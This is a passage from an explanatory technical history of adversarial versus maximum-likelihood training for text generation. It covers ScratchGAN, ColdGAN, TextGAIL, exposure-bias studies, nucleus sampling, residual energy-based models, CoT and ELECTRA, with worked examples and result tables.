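Caccia and colleagues concluded that exposure bias mattered less than the difficulties of adversarial training. They reasoned that if exposure bias were the main cause of poor samples, MLE should do worst on long text, where errors accumulate. But MLE still outperformed adversarial training on the news sentences.

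There is good evidence that adversarial training had serious difficulties of its own. In Semeniuta and colleagues' search, the smallest possible adversarial updates worked best. The best GANs in Caccia and colleagues' search also used the smallest learning rate, along with a lot of MLE pretraining. Tevet and colleagues found that adversarial training harmed the generator even with real prefixes, where exposure bias plays no part.

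The size of the exposure bias problem is less clear. The experiments show that the noisy gradients and lost variety of GANs were worse than the exposure bias of MLE, but exposure bias could still have harmed MLE considerably. The news sentences were also too short to be a demanding test of accumulated errors. Cooling may itself reduce exposure bias, because a lower temperature makes a model less likely to choose the improbable words that lead it into unfamiliar prefixes. If so, MLE won partly because it had an easy remedy, which would still be a good reason to choose it but would not show that the original diagnosis was wrong. To measure exposure bias directly, researchers would have to compare how a model continues real prefixes with how it continues its own.

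The results also come mostly from small LSTM generators with vocabularies of a few thousand tokens. Apart from Tevet and colleagues' character models, the generators wrote single sentences. Semeniuta and colleagues pointed out that their search might have missed a GAN that works well.

NLL-test and bits per character also favour MLE, because MLE trains on the same quantity. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues suspected that the language-model and reverse scores might be biased too, since both rely on language models trained by MLE. But BLEU and Self-BLEU use no trained model, and cooled MLE beat LeakGAN on both, so this bias can't explain the whole result. Human ratings would have been a better check. Semeniuta and colleagues collected them, but for a language model at its normal temperature, and none of these groups asked people to compare a GAN with an MLE model cooled to the same level of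 diversity.

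## ScratchGAN and the theory of why likelihood was enough, 2019–2022

Most of the language GANs in the 2018 comparisons started from a generator pretrained by MLE, and the best ones stayed close to that starting point, so it was still unclear whether adversarial training alone could teach a generator to write. In 2019, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues at DeepMind tested this with ScratchGAN, which used no likelihood training at any stage.

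### Training from random weights

ScratchGAN's generator and discriminator were both LSTMs, and the generator learned by REINFORCE. SeqGAN had learned little without pretraining, because nearly every random sentence got the same low reward. ScratchGAN's discriminator therefore scores the sentence after every word rather than only at the end. The reward for a word is

rₜ = 2D − 1

where D is the discriminator's probability that the text up to and including that word is real. Each word also gets credit for later rewards, which count for less the further away they are:

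Rₜ = rₜ + γ · rₜ₊₁ + γ² · rₜ₊₂ + …

Suppose the generator writes "the dog dog barked" and the four scores are 0.6, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.3. With γ = 0.23, the credits are 0.24, 0.19, −0.89 and −0.40, so the second "dog" receives most of the penalty. A γ of 0.23 worked best on news sentences, where a reward three words ahead counted for about 1% of its value. On Wikipedia text the best γ was 0.79, and a reward three words ahead counted for about half.

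ScratchGAN's second ingredient was large batches, with 512 sentences per update on news and 768 on Wikipedia. The noise in an averaged gradient shrinks with the square root of the number of sentences, so moving from 64, the batch size in the SeqGAN reimplementation described earlier, to 512 reduces it by a factor of about 2.8. ScratchGAN also used a moving average of past rewards as the baseline.

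The third was regularisation of the discriminator. A discriminator can memorise the training sentences and reject everything else, in which case the generator learns nothing about language from it. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues made memorising harder with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which pulls its parameters towards zero. They also used layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside the network at a steady scale. Finally, they gave the discriminator an explicit signal for each word's position, because without it the generator avoided both short and long sentences.

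To find out which parts mattered, the researchers began with a SeqGAN-like model that had per-word rewards but no pretraining, and added the other features one after another. The Fréchet distance on news (lower is better) fell from 0.084 to 0.015. Larger batches gave the biggest improvement, and regularisation also helped substantially. Each feature's gain depends partly on which others were already in place, so the experiment doesn't measure their separate effects exactly, but it suggests that noisy gradients had been a large part of the problem.

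Training was also stable, which was unusual for a language GAN. Across 50 runs with different random starting points, the Fréchet distance averaged 0.018 with a standard deviation of 0.0008, and no run diverged or collapsed.

Many other ideas did not work:

| What the researchers tried | Result |
|---|---|
| Wasserstein loss on the generator's raw scores | Failed |
| Generating all the word vectors of a sentence at once | Failed |
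| Starting with a simple discriminator and swapping in a complex one | Failed |
| Five discriminator updates per generator update | Failed |
| Small corpora such as the Penn Treebank | Discriminator quickly overfitted |
| Discriminators that read in both directions | Worked at times, but tended to overfit |
| Several discriminators or generators, or training against past versions | No gain over a single pair |
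| Hinge loss for the discriminator | No gain |
| Judging progress by the discriminator's probabilities | Unreliable |
| Judging a generator with a population of discriminators | Misleading when the whole population had stalled |

GANs had been attractive partly because they might generate a whole sentence at once instead of working left to right, but attempts to do this failed. ScratchGAN updated each network once per round, whereas SeqGAN's best setting updated the discriminator thousands of times. However, ScratchGAN's discriminator had a learning rate about a hundred times the generator's when trained on news.

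### What "comparable" meant

De Masson d'Autume and colleagues described ScratchGAN as comparable to MLE. It had a slightly better Fréchet distance on both corpora, and on Wikipedia text this held when they varied the softmax temperature. Fewer of its news sentences copied runs of five or more words from the training set. On BLEU and Self-BLEU it beat earlier GANs but only narrowed the gap to MLE, and the language-model scores suggested that MLE's output was more diverse.

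The largest difference was in perplexity, where ScratchGAN scored 154 on news and MLE 42, against 5,725 for random guessing. ScratchGAN gave a typical real word a probability about 3.7 times lower than MLE did, which makes a real 20-word sentence about 200 billion times less probable. On a logarithmic scale, ScratchGAN covered roughly three quarters of the distance from random guessing to MLE, which is impressive for a model that never trained to predict the next word of a real sentence. Perplexity favours MLE, but a gap this large also means that ScratchGAN missed much of what people write.

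The Fréchet result should also be given less weight. The researchers kept the version of ScratchGAN with the best Fréchet distance on validation text but chose the MLE model by its perplexity. Each model therefore had an advantage on the measure used to select it.

The paper describes ScratchGAN as giving up some local consistency for slightly better global consistency. Its samples have recognisable topics but lack coherence from phrase to phrase, as in "a young brothers has took an advantage of operator". The MLE samples aren't good either, and the paper reports no human ratings of the two. "Comparable" therefore meant that the two models had different mixes of faults but broadly similar quality. ScratchGAN showed that pretraining was unnecessary, but it gave people who already had a working language model little reason to switch.

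### Adversarial training on top of pretrained models

Two groups then took the opposite approach, giving adversarial training the strongest start they could by using transformers that other researchers had pretrained on large amounts of text. Transformers are networks that relate all the words in a text through attention.

Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2020), in *ColdGANs*, traced the trouble to the way a generator explores. They trained discriminators on a summariser's output at different temperatures. The discriminator trained on samples at temperature 1 gave human summaries an average probability of 0.79 of being human and the generator's most predictable summaries 0.76, so it barely distinguished the two. Those predictable summaries are close to the ones people would use, so a reward based on this discriminator is a poor guide for training.

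ColdGAN therefore samples at a low temperature and trains the discriminator on these samples. Low-temperature samples would normally bias the policy gradient, so ColdGAN weights each one by its probability at temperature 1 divided by its probability under the colder sampling rule. In the earlier three-word example, cooling raised one word's probability from 0.6 to 0.78 and cut another's from 0.1 to 0.02. The first word gets a weight of 0.77 and the second 4.6, because the cold sampler draws it too rarely. For a fixed discriminator, the average gradient is the same as before, but the two networks learn from different sentences.

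The two tasks were writing a question that a given passage answers and summarising news articles. BLEU-4 measures overlap with human-written questions, and ROUGE-L measures overlap with human-written summaries. Higher is better for both. The ColdGAN rows show the version that mixed low temperatures with nucleus sampling, which also favours more probable words.

| Model | Question writing, BLEU-4 | Summarisation, ROUGE-L |
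|---|---|---|
| T5-small, MLE | 19.65 | 40.37 |
| T5-small, ordinary GAN | 18.84 | 36.42 |
| T5-small, ColdGAN | 20.55 | 40.61 |
| BART, MLE | 22.68 | 40.90 |
| BART, ColdGAN | 23.05 | 41.12 |

The ordinary GAN worsened results on both tasks, as earlier studies would predict, while ColdGAN improved them slightly. The question-writing gain for T5-small is unlikely to be luck, since the standard deviation over ten runs was below 0.09. Scialom and colleagues also reported that ColdGAN beat MLE along the whole quality–diversity curve on news sentences, which they believed no GAN had done before.

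Three professional English speakers rated the questions generated by BART from 1 to 5. Adversarial training with ColdGAN raised fluency from 3.80 to 4.36, while relevance barely changed (4.43 to 4.45) and answerability fell slightly (4.11 to 4.01). Human-written questions scored 3.66 for fluency, perhaps because people write less formally.

*TextGAIL* (Wu, Li and Yu, 2020) used GPT-2, OpenAI's language model, as the generator and RoBERTa, a model pretrained to understand text, as the discriminator. The discriminator compares the realism of a generated text with that of a real one for the same prompt, instead of scoring each alone. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits how far one update can change the generator. At first, 30% of the generator's training examples were human texts with a fixed reward, much like the human replies that Li and colleagues had mixed into dialogue training.

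Five crowd workers judged each of 100 pairs of texts per task. The MLE model was GPT-2 fine-tuned on the same data, and Wu and colleagues tuned its sampling settings to reduce repetition.

| Task | Preferred TextGAIL | Preferred MLE |
|---|---|---|
| Image captions, no prompt | 31.2% | 27.6% |
| News sentences, no prompt | 44.2% | 44.2% |
| A sentence using three given words | 59.6% | 34.6% |
| An ending for a short story | 60.5% | 23.4% |

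Human readers compared TextGAIL with a well-sampled MLE model, a test the 2018 studies lacked. They clearly preferred TextGAIL when the models were given a prompt, but there was no significant difference without one. Wu and colleagues thought the discriminator gave better rewards when it could compare two texts written for the same prompt.

TextGAIL's discriminator also drew on outside knowledge from RoBERTa's pretraining. On a separate test of choosing the sensible ending for a story, it was right 79.1% of the time, compared with 69.6% for the fine-tuned GPT-2, which picked the ending to which it assigned the higher probability. A discriminator without RoBERTa's pretraining scored 51.2%, about the same as guessing. TextGAIL therefore used two pretrained models and its MLE baseline only one, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

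TextGAIL was also fragile. On the three-word task, its perplexity rose from 14.9 to 111 without PPO and to 133 without the human examples. Training the pretrained models with SeqGAN's original procedure also failed, giving a perplexity of 140. ColdGAN and TextGAIL are good evidence that adversarial training can improve a strong model, but both needed likelihood training to produce that model.

### A successful discriminator shows how to raise likelihood

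By 2022 the experiments favoured MLE, but little theory explained why. *Why GANs are overkill for NLP* (Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai, 2022) argued that adversarial training is mostly a roundabout way of maximising likelihood.

Suppose a discriminator detects that some feature, such as a word repeated twice in a row, appears in 10% of real texts and 30% of generated ones. We can correct this without adversarial training by dividing the model's probability for every text with the feature by 3 and multiplying its probability for every other text by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29. The probabilities still add up to 1, and the feature now appears in 10% of generated texts.

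The change also raises the average log-probability of real text. One real text in ten has the feature and loses ln 3, or 1.099 nats. The other nine each gain ln 1.29, or 0.251 nats. The average gain is

0.9 × 0.251 − 0.1 × 1.099 = 0.116 nats

The forward KL divergence therefore falls by the same amount. The discriminator has found an improvement that maximum likelihood would also reward.

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues proved a general version. Let f(Y) be a score between 0 and 1 that is high for suspicious texts, and let a be its advantage, the average score on generated text minus the average on the training text. Define a new model by

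q′(Y) = q(Y) · e^(−a·f(Y)) / Z

where Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The new model's average negative log-likelihood on the training text is lower by at least a²/2. In the example, a is 0.2 and the guarantee is 0.02 nats. The actual reduction is 0.036, and the feature still appears in 26% of generated texts, because this is a deliberately cautious step. Repeating it brings the total towards 0.116.

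The converse also holds. If another model q′ gives the training text a higher likelihood than q does, the ratio q(Y)/q′(Y) can serve as a discriminator, because it tends to be larger for text that q generated than for training text. The proof requires the two models' probabilities to stay within some fixed factor of each other. A discriminator can therefore beat the generator if and only if the generator's likelihood can be improved.

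Maximum-likelihood and adversarial training have exactly the same solution for log-linear models, which give each text a weighted sum of fixed features and turn the sums into probabilities with a softmax. The derivative of the forward KL with respect to each weight is that feature's advantage as a discriminator. At the maximum-likelihood solution every derivative is zero, so none of the features can separate real text from generated text. A GAN whose discriminator used these features would arrive at the same model if it converged.

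A model of single-word frequencies is the simplest case. An adversarial trainer could generate text, detect that "the" is too rare, raise its probability and repeat. After many rounds, the model would match the frequencies in the training text, which a program can find by counting the words once.

### Correcting one token at a time

The general correction is impractical because computing Z means adding up a term for every possible text. REINFORCE avoids the same impossibly long sum by sampling. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues avoided it by changing the discriminator's task. Their discriminator gets a real prefix and must tell the real next token from one the model proposed.

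The correction now applies to each next-token distribution separately. The program lowers the probabilities of suspicious tokens and rescales over the vocabulary, which requires a sum with only one term per vocabulary token. If the discriminator's average advantage is b, the loss on a sequence of N tokens falls by at least N · b²/2. An advantage of 0.2 over 20 tokens guarantees a reduction of at least 0.4 nats.

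Because the loss can't fall below zero, the process must end. A model that starts at 5 nats per token needs at most 1,000 rounds before the available discriminators' advantage drops below 0.1. Each round adds a discriminator to the model, which makes the network bigger and raises its likelihood. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues concluded that one might as well train a bigger network by maximum likelihood from the start.

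The argument holds only if the generator is flexible enough to learn whatever differences the discriminator finds. Their counterexample is a model of human ages that must spread its probability evenly from 0 to some maximum. Maximum likelihood sets the maximum at 119, the age of the oldest living person at the time, because any lower value would give that age zero probability. The model then gives about 17% of its probability to ages of 100 or more, which a discriminator could easily spot as too much. A lower maximum would look more realistic. The LSTMs of 2016 to 2018 were far more flexible than this model but still couldn't fit real text closely, so the theory alone could not rule out an advantage for GANs, and the case against the GANs of that period rests on the experiments.

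The guarantees also cover only the training text. A discriminator that had memorised that text would have a large advantage, and the correction would improve the training score while making the model worse on new text. ScratchGAN's designers regularised their discriminator to counter the same risk.

The next-token discriminator receives only real prefixes, so it can't detect faults that appear when the model continues its own text. Correcting a feature of the whole text, such as an ending that contradicts the opening, would require estimating how each candidate token changes the chance of that feature appearing later. SeqGAN used rollouts for this kind of estimate, which took a lot of computation. The efficient version of the theory therefore leaves open whether exposure bias, the mismatch between training on real prefixes and generating from the model's own, does serious harm.

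### Cutting off the tail

A change in sampling had meanwhile weakened the practical case for GANs. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found that when good language models wrote long passages, searching for the most probable text produced bland or endlessly repetitive output. Drawing words from the full distribution also produced poor text, because of what they called its unreliable tail, the many words that each have a small probability.

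The tail matters because a long text draws from it often. If unsuitable words together have a 5% probability at each step, a 20-word sentence will contain at least one of them 64% of the time.

Their remedy was nucleus sampling. *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (2021) gives the exact rule. At each step, the program finds the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a chosen value p. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the probabilities of the tokens it kept. For example, after "the dog" a model might give "barked" a probability of 0.50, "ran" 0.30 and "slept" 0.15, and split the last 0.05 among thousands of other words. With p = 0.9, the program keeps the three verbs and changes their probabilities to 0.53, 0.32 and 0.16. Where hundreds of words would fit, it keeps hundreds, whereas the older top-k sampling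 always keeps the same number.

Nucleus sampling corrects the kind of error that maximum likelihood penalizes only lightly. In the earlier example of a language with two good sentences and one junk sentence, model 1 had the better forward KL but produced junk 30% of the time. If each sentence is treated as one choice and p is 0.6, nucleus sampling keeps only the two good sentences and gives each a probability of 0.5. The reverse KL falls from 0.78 to 0.01 nats, but the forward KL becomes infinite because the junk sentence occasionally occurs in real text and the sampler can no longer produce it. Realism had been the main attraction of the adversarial objective, and a sampling rule could provide much of it without further training.

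In 2019, Holtzman and colleagues reported that nucleus sampling produced the best long-form text of the methods they tested, with high human ratings and about as much diversity as human writing. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) gave a theoretical reason for its success. They proved that discarding tokens below a suitable probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero probability of occurring in real text.

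*Straight to the Gradient* (2021) points out that sampling does not repair the model itself, and reports that sampling methods produced poor text in tasks where the input largely directs the output. Unlikelihood training, an alternative, adds a penalty to MLE for giving probability to chosen unwanted tokens, such as repeats, but still needs no discriminator.

### How much harm did exposure bias do?

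*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) measured exposure bias directly in an LSTM and a transformer trained on Wikipedia. After a real 20-word opening, the researchers gave the model between 20 and 60 more words, either real or generated, and scored the next 20 words it wrote. If errors accumulate, generated prefixes should lead to worse text than real ones, and the gap should widen as the prefixes get longer.

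Replacing generated prefixes with real ones improved the automatic scores by about 1% or less, and the gap did not grow with length. Human raters also saw little difference. After 60 words, they rated the quality of the continuations 3.61 out of 5 for real prefixes and 3.59 for generated ones. The scores for consistency with the preceding text were 3.93 and 3.80, but a prefix that makes less sense also lowers that rating.

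He and colleagues then shuffled the words of real prefixes. This did lower BLEU, by roughly 6 to 10%, but the text recovered as the model generated more. They called this self-recovery and suggested that it stops small errors from building up.

They also tested two GANs on an artificial task in which one trained model stood in for the true language. For each generator, they measured how far its next-word probabilities were from that model's. With MLE, the error was 1 to 3% larger after generated prefixes than after real ones. ScratchGAN's error was mostly smaller after its own prefixes. Adversarial training had thus removed exposure bias, as its supporters had hoped, but the problem was too small for this to make up for ScratchGAN's other weaknesses. He and colleagues cautioned that a low score on their measures doesn't mean good text, because a model that ignores all previous words has no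 exposure bias.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) disputed this conclusion in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, treating text generation as imitation learning. If the average error per word is ε on prefixes from real text, then in theory the total error over T words lies between T · ε, if errors do not compound, and T² · ε in the worst case. For an average error of 0.1 and 100 words, the range is 10 to 1,000.

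They had GPT-2 continue 20,000 Wikipedia passages, up to a total length of 512 tokens, and found that the error grew almost with the square of the length. Perplexity tracked the error on real prefixes almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.9997) but was a poor guide to the error on generated ones (0.40). The size of the effect depended on how GPT-2 chose its words:

| Way of choosing words | Extra error due to generated prefixes | Repeated four-token runs |
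|---|---|---|
| Always the most probable | 61% | 0.90 |
| Beam search | 70% | 0.81 |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 39% | 0.19 |
| Sampling, temperature 1.2 | 25% | 0.16 |
| Top-k sampling | 35% | 0.17 |
| Nucleus sampling | 49% | 0.22 |

The share of repeated runs in human text was 0.03. When GPT-2 always chose the most probable word, it could get stuck repeating itself. In one example, it wrote the same sentence about a blockade again and again.

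These figures are evidence against the idea that cooling helped MLE by reducing exposure bias. The extra error was smallest at the highest temperature, and it was larger for nucleus sampling than for plain sampling. Cooling and truncation probably help by removing unsuitable words at each step, and this benefit can outweigh the added tendency to repeat.

Part of the disagreement comes from what each group measured. He and colleagues mostly used plain sampling and prefixes of up to about 100 words, while Arora and colleagues followed much longer texts and found the most severe problems without random sampling. Arora and colleagues' stand-in for the true language, a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia, is also open to question. The model under test had no such tuning, and that difference alone may have made the two models' predictions diverge more as the generated text drifted away from Wikipedia's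 style. The copy's predictions may also be unreliable after a strange prefix.

Scialom and colleagues trained one discriminator on ordinary generated text and another on real text in which the model had supplied only the last token. The first was more accurate, and its advantage grew with the length of the text, which suggests that errors accumulate. But the second was also fairly accurate, so much of the detectable difference between generated and real text did not come from the model continuing its own output. Exposure bias seems to be real, and serious for long texts generated without random sampling, but these measurements don't support treating it as the main defect of likelihood training.

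### Larger models

The other remedy was scale. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues recalled that interest in language GANs had grown because people could easily tell the output of likelihood-trained models from human writing. The breakthrough then came from very large transformers trained by ordinary maximum likelihood, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Google's PaLM.

The ColdGAN experiments allow a rough comparison between adversarial training and switching to a larger model. On question writing, adversarial training raised T5-small's BLEU-4 score by 0.90. Replacing T5-small, which has 60 million parameters, with BART, which has 400 million, raised it by 3.03 with MLE alone. Adversarial training then added only 0.37 to BART's score. On summarisation the gains were smaller, at 0.24 ROUGE-L from adversarial training and 0.53 from the change of model. BART differs from T5 in design as well as size,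 and Scialom and colleagues had tuned the adversarial settings on T5-small, so these figures don't isolate the effect of scale. Still, changing the model gave the larger gain on both tasks, without a discriminator or the precautions that kept adversarial training stable.

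## Discriminators trained or used to help the generator, 2018–2022

Language GANs fell out of favour as generators, but discriminators remained good at telling generated text from human text. *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text* (2020) reported that a discriminator could easily recognise text from the best language models of the time, though less easily when it had to generalise far beyond its training data. The discriminator had evidently learned something about text that the generator hadn't, and a single noisy reward was a poor way to convey it to the generator. Goodfellow had remarked that a discriminator is more like a teacher than an opponent, and from 2018 researchers began to design systems that treated it as a teacher.

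Papers from this period used the word "cooperative" for several arrangements. A discriminator can help choose what a trained generator writes, without changing the generator. Two networks can train on one shared objective, as in CoT. One network can also help produce the text on which the other trains, as in ELECTRA, SelfGAN and Generative Cooperative Networks.

### Guiding a generator that stays fixed

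Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Write with Cooperative Discriminators*, tried to improve long passages from a recurrent language model, which tended to be generic, repetitive and self-contradictory. This was a year before the same group introduced nucleus sampling. Their system takes five sentences of context, x, and looks for a five-sentence continuation, y, with a high value of

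f(x, y) = log q(y | x) + λ₁s₁ + λ₂s₂ + λ₃s₃ + λ₄s₄

Here q is the language model, each s is a discriminator's score, and each λ is a learned weight. The discriminators draw on the maxims of the philosopher Paul Grice, who proposed that people in conversation try to be informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Each learns to recognise a different fault, and only two train on text from the generator. Crowd workers compared hotel reviews written with one discriminator to reviews from the plain language model. The table gives the results, and the remaining judgements were ties.

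| Discriminator | What it learns to tell apart | Preferred guided text | Preferred plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Human from generated text, using only each word's similarity to recent words | 50% | 27% |
| Style | Human from generated text, using only the choice of words | 38% | 38% |
| Relevance | The true continuation from a human continuation of another passage | 36% | 42% |
| Contradiction | Sentences that contradict or follow from earlier ones from those that do neither | 39% | 41% |
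| All four | | 47% | 34% |

The program builds the continuation word by word. It keeps ten candidates, extends each with the ten words the language model finds most probable, and samples ten of the resulting hundred according to their score f. Holtzman and colleagues first tried scoring candidates only after the language model had finished them, but the candidates were then too similar for the discriminators to make much difference. To set the weights λ, the program compares the score of its own continuation with that of the human one and adjusts the weights to bring the two scores closer.

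On passages from novels, judges preferred the discriminator-guided text in 47% of cases and the plain model's in 32%. Against SeqGAN, the figures were 63% and 17%. The repetition discriminator seems to account for most of the gain, since it did at least as well alone as all four discriminators did together. The plain model chose its text by beam search, which the same group later found to cause repetition. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from correcting a problem caused by the search, and random sampling could have fixed part of it without any discriminator.

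Judges even preferred the guided continuations of novels to the real ones, by 53% to 29%. Holtzman and colleagues did not treat this result as a success. The real continuations were more surprising and referred back to earlier events, but crowd workers paid by the item had little reason to read closely enough to notice. For hotel reviews, where a shallow reading is enough, judges preferred the human text by 57% to 25%.

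Each discriminator in this system learns to recognise one fault in a fixed set of examples, and the generator has already finished training, so the models don't compete. Training is therefore stable, but the discriminators never train on guided text and can't learn to recognise faults that remain or that the guidance introduces. One published review generated this way recommends the hotel twice in slightly different words and switches from "we" to "I" halfway through.

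### Residual energy-based models

Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*, used a single discriminator and gave the combination a probabilistic meaning. Their model multiplies the language model's probability by a correction:

q′(Y) = q(Y) · exp(−E(Y)) / Z

The energy E(Y) is low for text that looks human, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The model is called "residual" because E only has to learn to correct q's errors. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues later used a correction of the same form to prove that a successful discriminator can raise likelihood.

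To learn E, Deng and colleagues trained a discriminator to tell human continuations from the language model's, with D(Y) = 1/(1 + exp(E(Y))). Rearranging gives

exp(−E(Y)) = D(Y)/(1 − D(Y))

An ideal discriminator yields the density ratio p(Y)/q(Y), and multiplying this by the generator's distribution q(Y) gives the true distribution p(Y). MaliGAN used the same ratio as a reward to train the generator. The residual model leaves the generator unchanged and applies the ratio as a correction each time it produces text.

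Z is again impractical to compute, so the program samples a set of candidates from the language model and picks one of them with probability proportional to exp(−E). Take the three endings to "the old river" from the SeqGAN example:

| Ending | Discriminator's score D | Energy E | Weight exp(−E) | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | 0.2 | 1.39 | 0.25 | 10% |
| Dull but grammatical | 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 28% |
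| Decent | 0.6 | −0.41 | 1.50 | 62% |

The language model has already drawn the candidates in proportion to q, so the weights don't include it. With unlimited candidates, this procedure would sample exactly from q′. Deng and colleagues used 10,000 candidates for each 40-token continuation, so the language model generated 400,000 tokens for every 40 that were kept.

Adding a discriminator also adds parameters, and a bigger language model might have made equally good use of them. The comparison on news text, where lower perplexity is better, addresses this:

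| Model | Parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 203 million | 17.57 |
| Larger language model | 408 million | 15.74 |
| Language model with a discriminator that reads left to right | 406 million | about 15.6 |
| Language model with a discriminator that reads both ways | 328 million | about 14.6 |

A left-to-right discriminator was hardly better than a larger language model, and the two were equal on fiction. The advantage came from reading in both directions, which a discriminator can do because it scores finished text, whereas a left-to-right generator can't use words it hasn't written yet. This is a more specific reason for keeping a discriminator than any given in the work on language GANs. The advantage held with deeper models, where a two-way discriminator lowered perplexity to 12.4, compared with 13.9 for a language model of the same total size.

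The perplexities of the combined models are estimates, since they depend on Z. The estimates were very close to the exact values at the last token of each text, where an exact calculation is possible. Human judges also preferred text from the versions with a two-way discriminator over text from the plain language models in 56 to 60% of comparisons. They showed no clear preference for the larger language model over the smaller one, despite its lower perplexity.

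The discriminator only has to recognise text from one unchanging source, so its training is ordinary classification, without the shifting targets of a GAN. But the result can only be as good as the candidates. If the language model is weak, the discriminator learns to spot a few crude faults without learning what good text looks like, and the program might have to draw an impractical number of candidates to find a good one.

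A discriminator that nobody has tried to fool may also have blind spots. Deng and colleagues cite a finding by Bakhtin and others that such a discriminator is not robust to random changes in the text. Blind spots do more harm when there are many candidates. For an ideal discriminator the average weight is 1, so 10,000 candidates have a total weight of about 10,000. If the discriminator gives one bad candidate a score of 0.9999, that candidate's weight is 9,999 and the program will choose it about half the time.

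### CoT: two networks that lower the same loss

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *CoT*, replaced the discriminator altogether. Sidi Lu, who had also led the survey that found language GANs so prone to mode collapse, wanted to minimise the Jensen–Shannon divergence as a GAN does, but without REINFORCE or a contest between networks. The new second network, the mediator, is a language model. It learns the equal mixture of real and generated text:

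m*(Y) = ½ · p(Y) + ½ · q(Y)

Each round of CoT (short for cooperative training) has two updates:

1. Combine equal numbers of real and generated sentences, and train the mediator on them by maximum likelihood.
2. Sample sentences from the generator, and at every position move its next-token probabilities towards the mediator's.

In the earlier example, the language has two good sentences, each with a real frequency of 0.495, and the model produces one of them 98% of the time. The mixture gives that sentence a probability of about 0.74. If the generator copies each mixture exactly, the next two mixtures give it about 0.62 and 0.56. Every round halves the remaining error because half of the mediator's training text is always real.

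A GAN needs a minimax step because its discriminator provides a lower bound on the JS divergence. The discriminator has to raise this bound to make it accurate, and the generator has to lower it to improve. A mediator provides an upper bound instead. For any mediator m,

½ · KL(p‖m) + ½ · KL(q‖m) = JS(p, q) + KL(m*‖m)

The right-hand side is at least the JS divergence, because KL divergence is never negative. The mediator lowers the total by fitting the mixture better, and the generator lowers it by moving towards the mediator. Since both updates reduce the same quantity, neither network is trained to undo the other's progress.

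Lu and colleagues describe the training as a joint maximisation instead of a minimax, with both networks maximising the mediator's average log-probability on real and generated text. Their printed joint objective omits the generator's entropy, so following it literally would lead the generator to repeat whichever sentence the mediator assigns the highest probability. The update they derive includes the entropy, which keeps the generator's output varied.

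At a prefix s, the generator's loss is the sum, over every token v in the vocabulary, of

q(v | s) · log(q(v | s)/m(v | s))

If the generator gives "flows" and "sings" a probability of 0.5 each after some prefix, and the mediator gives them 0.7 and 0.3, the loss is 0.087 nats. Its gradient shifts probability from "sings" to "flows" whichever word the generator sampled, whereas REINFORCE uses only the sampled word and a single score.

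One part of the gradient still required REINFORCE. It accounts for how changing a word's probability changes which prefixes come up later. Lu and colleagues dropped this part, which greatly reduced the noise and, in their measurements during training, made little difference to the gradient's direction. The simplified update has the right solution if the generator is flexible enough to match the mediator after every prefix. A less flexible generator has to compromise, and the update then ignores how one word affects the rest of the sentence.

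CoT needed no pretraining. In the oracle test, it improved on both MLE and SeqGAN:

| Model | NLL-oracle | NLL-test, end of training | NLL-test, best point | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE | 9.08 | 8.97 | 7.60 | 16 |
| SeqGAN | 8.68 | 10.10 | Reached during MLE pretraining | 818 |
| CoT | 8.19 | 8.03 | 7.54 | 54 |

The MLE model had badly overfitted by the end of training, as the large gap between its best and final NLL-test scores shows. At their best points, MLE and CoT scored almost the same. On news sentences, Lu and colleagues reported that CoT had a higher BLEU-5 than an MLE model with the same architecture (0.152 against 0.105) and a slightly better NLL-test score (2.247 against 2.365). They did not vary the MLE model's temperature.

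Caccia and colleagues found in their temperature sweep that cooperative training (CoT) matched maximum likelihood estimation (MLE) on synthetic oracle data but did worse on real text.

A short calculation suggests why CoT should at best match maximum likelihood. The mediator's gradient is the average of ∇log m(Y) over an equal mix of real and generated sentences. Once the generator exactly copies the mediator, the generated half averages to zero, because a model's probabilities always add up to 1. That leaves the real half, which is the gradient of maximum likelihood. So if the two networks converge to the same distribution, they do so at a point where maximum likelihood would also have stopped. CoT could still get there by a path that overfits less, which would explain its advantage over an overtrained MLE model. On real text, its disadvantage was that the generator learned only through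 the mediator.

The mediator could also overfit. When Lu and colleagues trained it on more batches per round without precautions, the generator's NLL-oracle improved but the JS divergence got worse, and they had to add dropout.

The mediator is trained to predict text and the generator to match the mediator, so neither benefits when the other fails. Neither is trained to detect errors they share. If both networks fail to retain a sentence's subject beyond fifteen words, the generator matches the mediator perfectly and its loss is zero, even though a discriminator that reads the whole sentence might have detected the error.

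### ELECTRA: a generator that sets exercises

Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020) designed *ELECTRA* to produce a good discriminator rather than a good generator. BERT, the standard model for language understanding at the time, learns by predicting hidden words, usually 15% of the text, so it gets no direct training signal from the other 85%. In ELECTRA, a small generator fills the hidden positions with plausible words, and the discriminator decides whether each word in the text is the original. If the text is "the dog barked at the cat" and the generator replaces "barked" with "slept", the right answer is "replaced" for that word and "original" for the other five. If the generator guesses "barked", the right answer for that word is also "original". After training, researchers discard the generator and adapt the discriminator to tasks such as answering questions.

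With the same amount of computation, a base-sized ELECTRA scored 85.1 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, while BERT scored 82.2. Most of the gain came from learning on every word. When Clark and colleagues trained the discriminator only on the 15% of positions that were hidden, its score dropped from 85.0 to 82.4.

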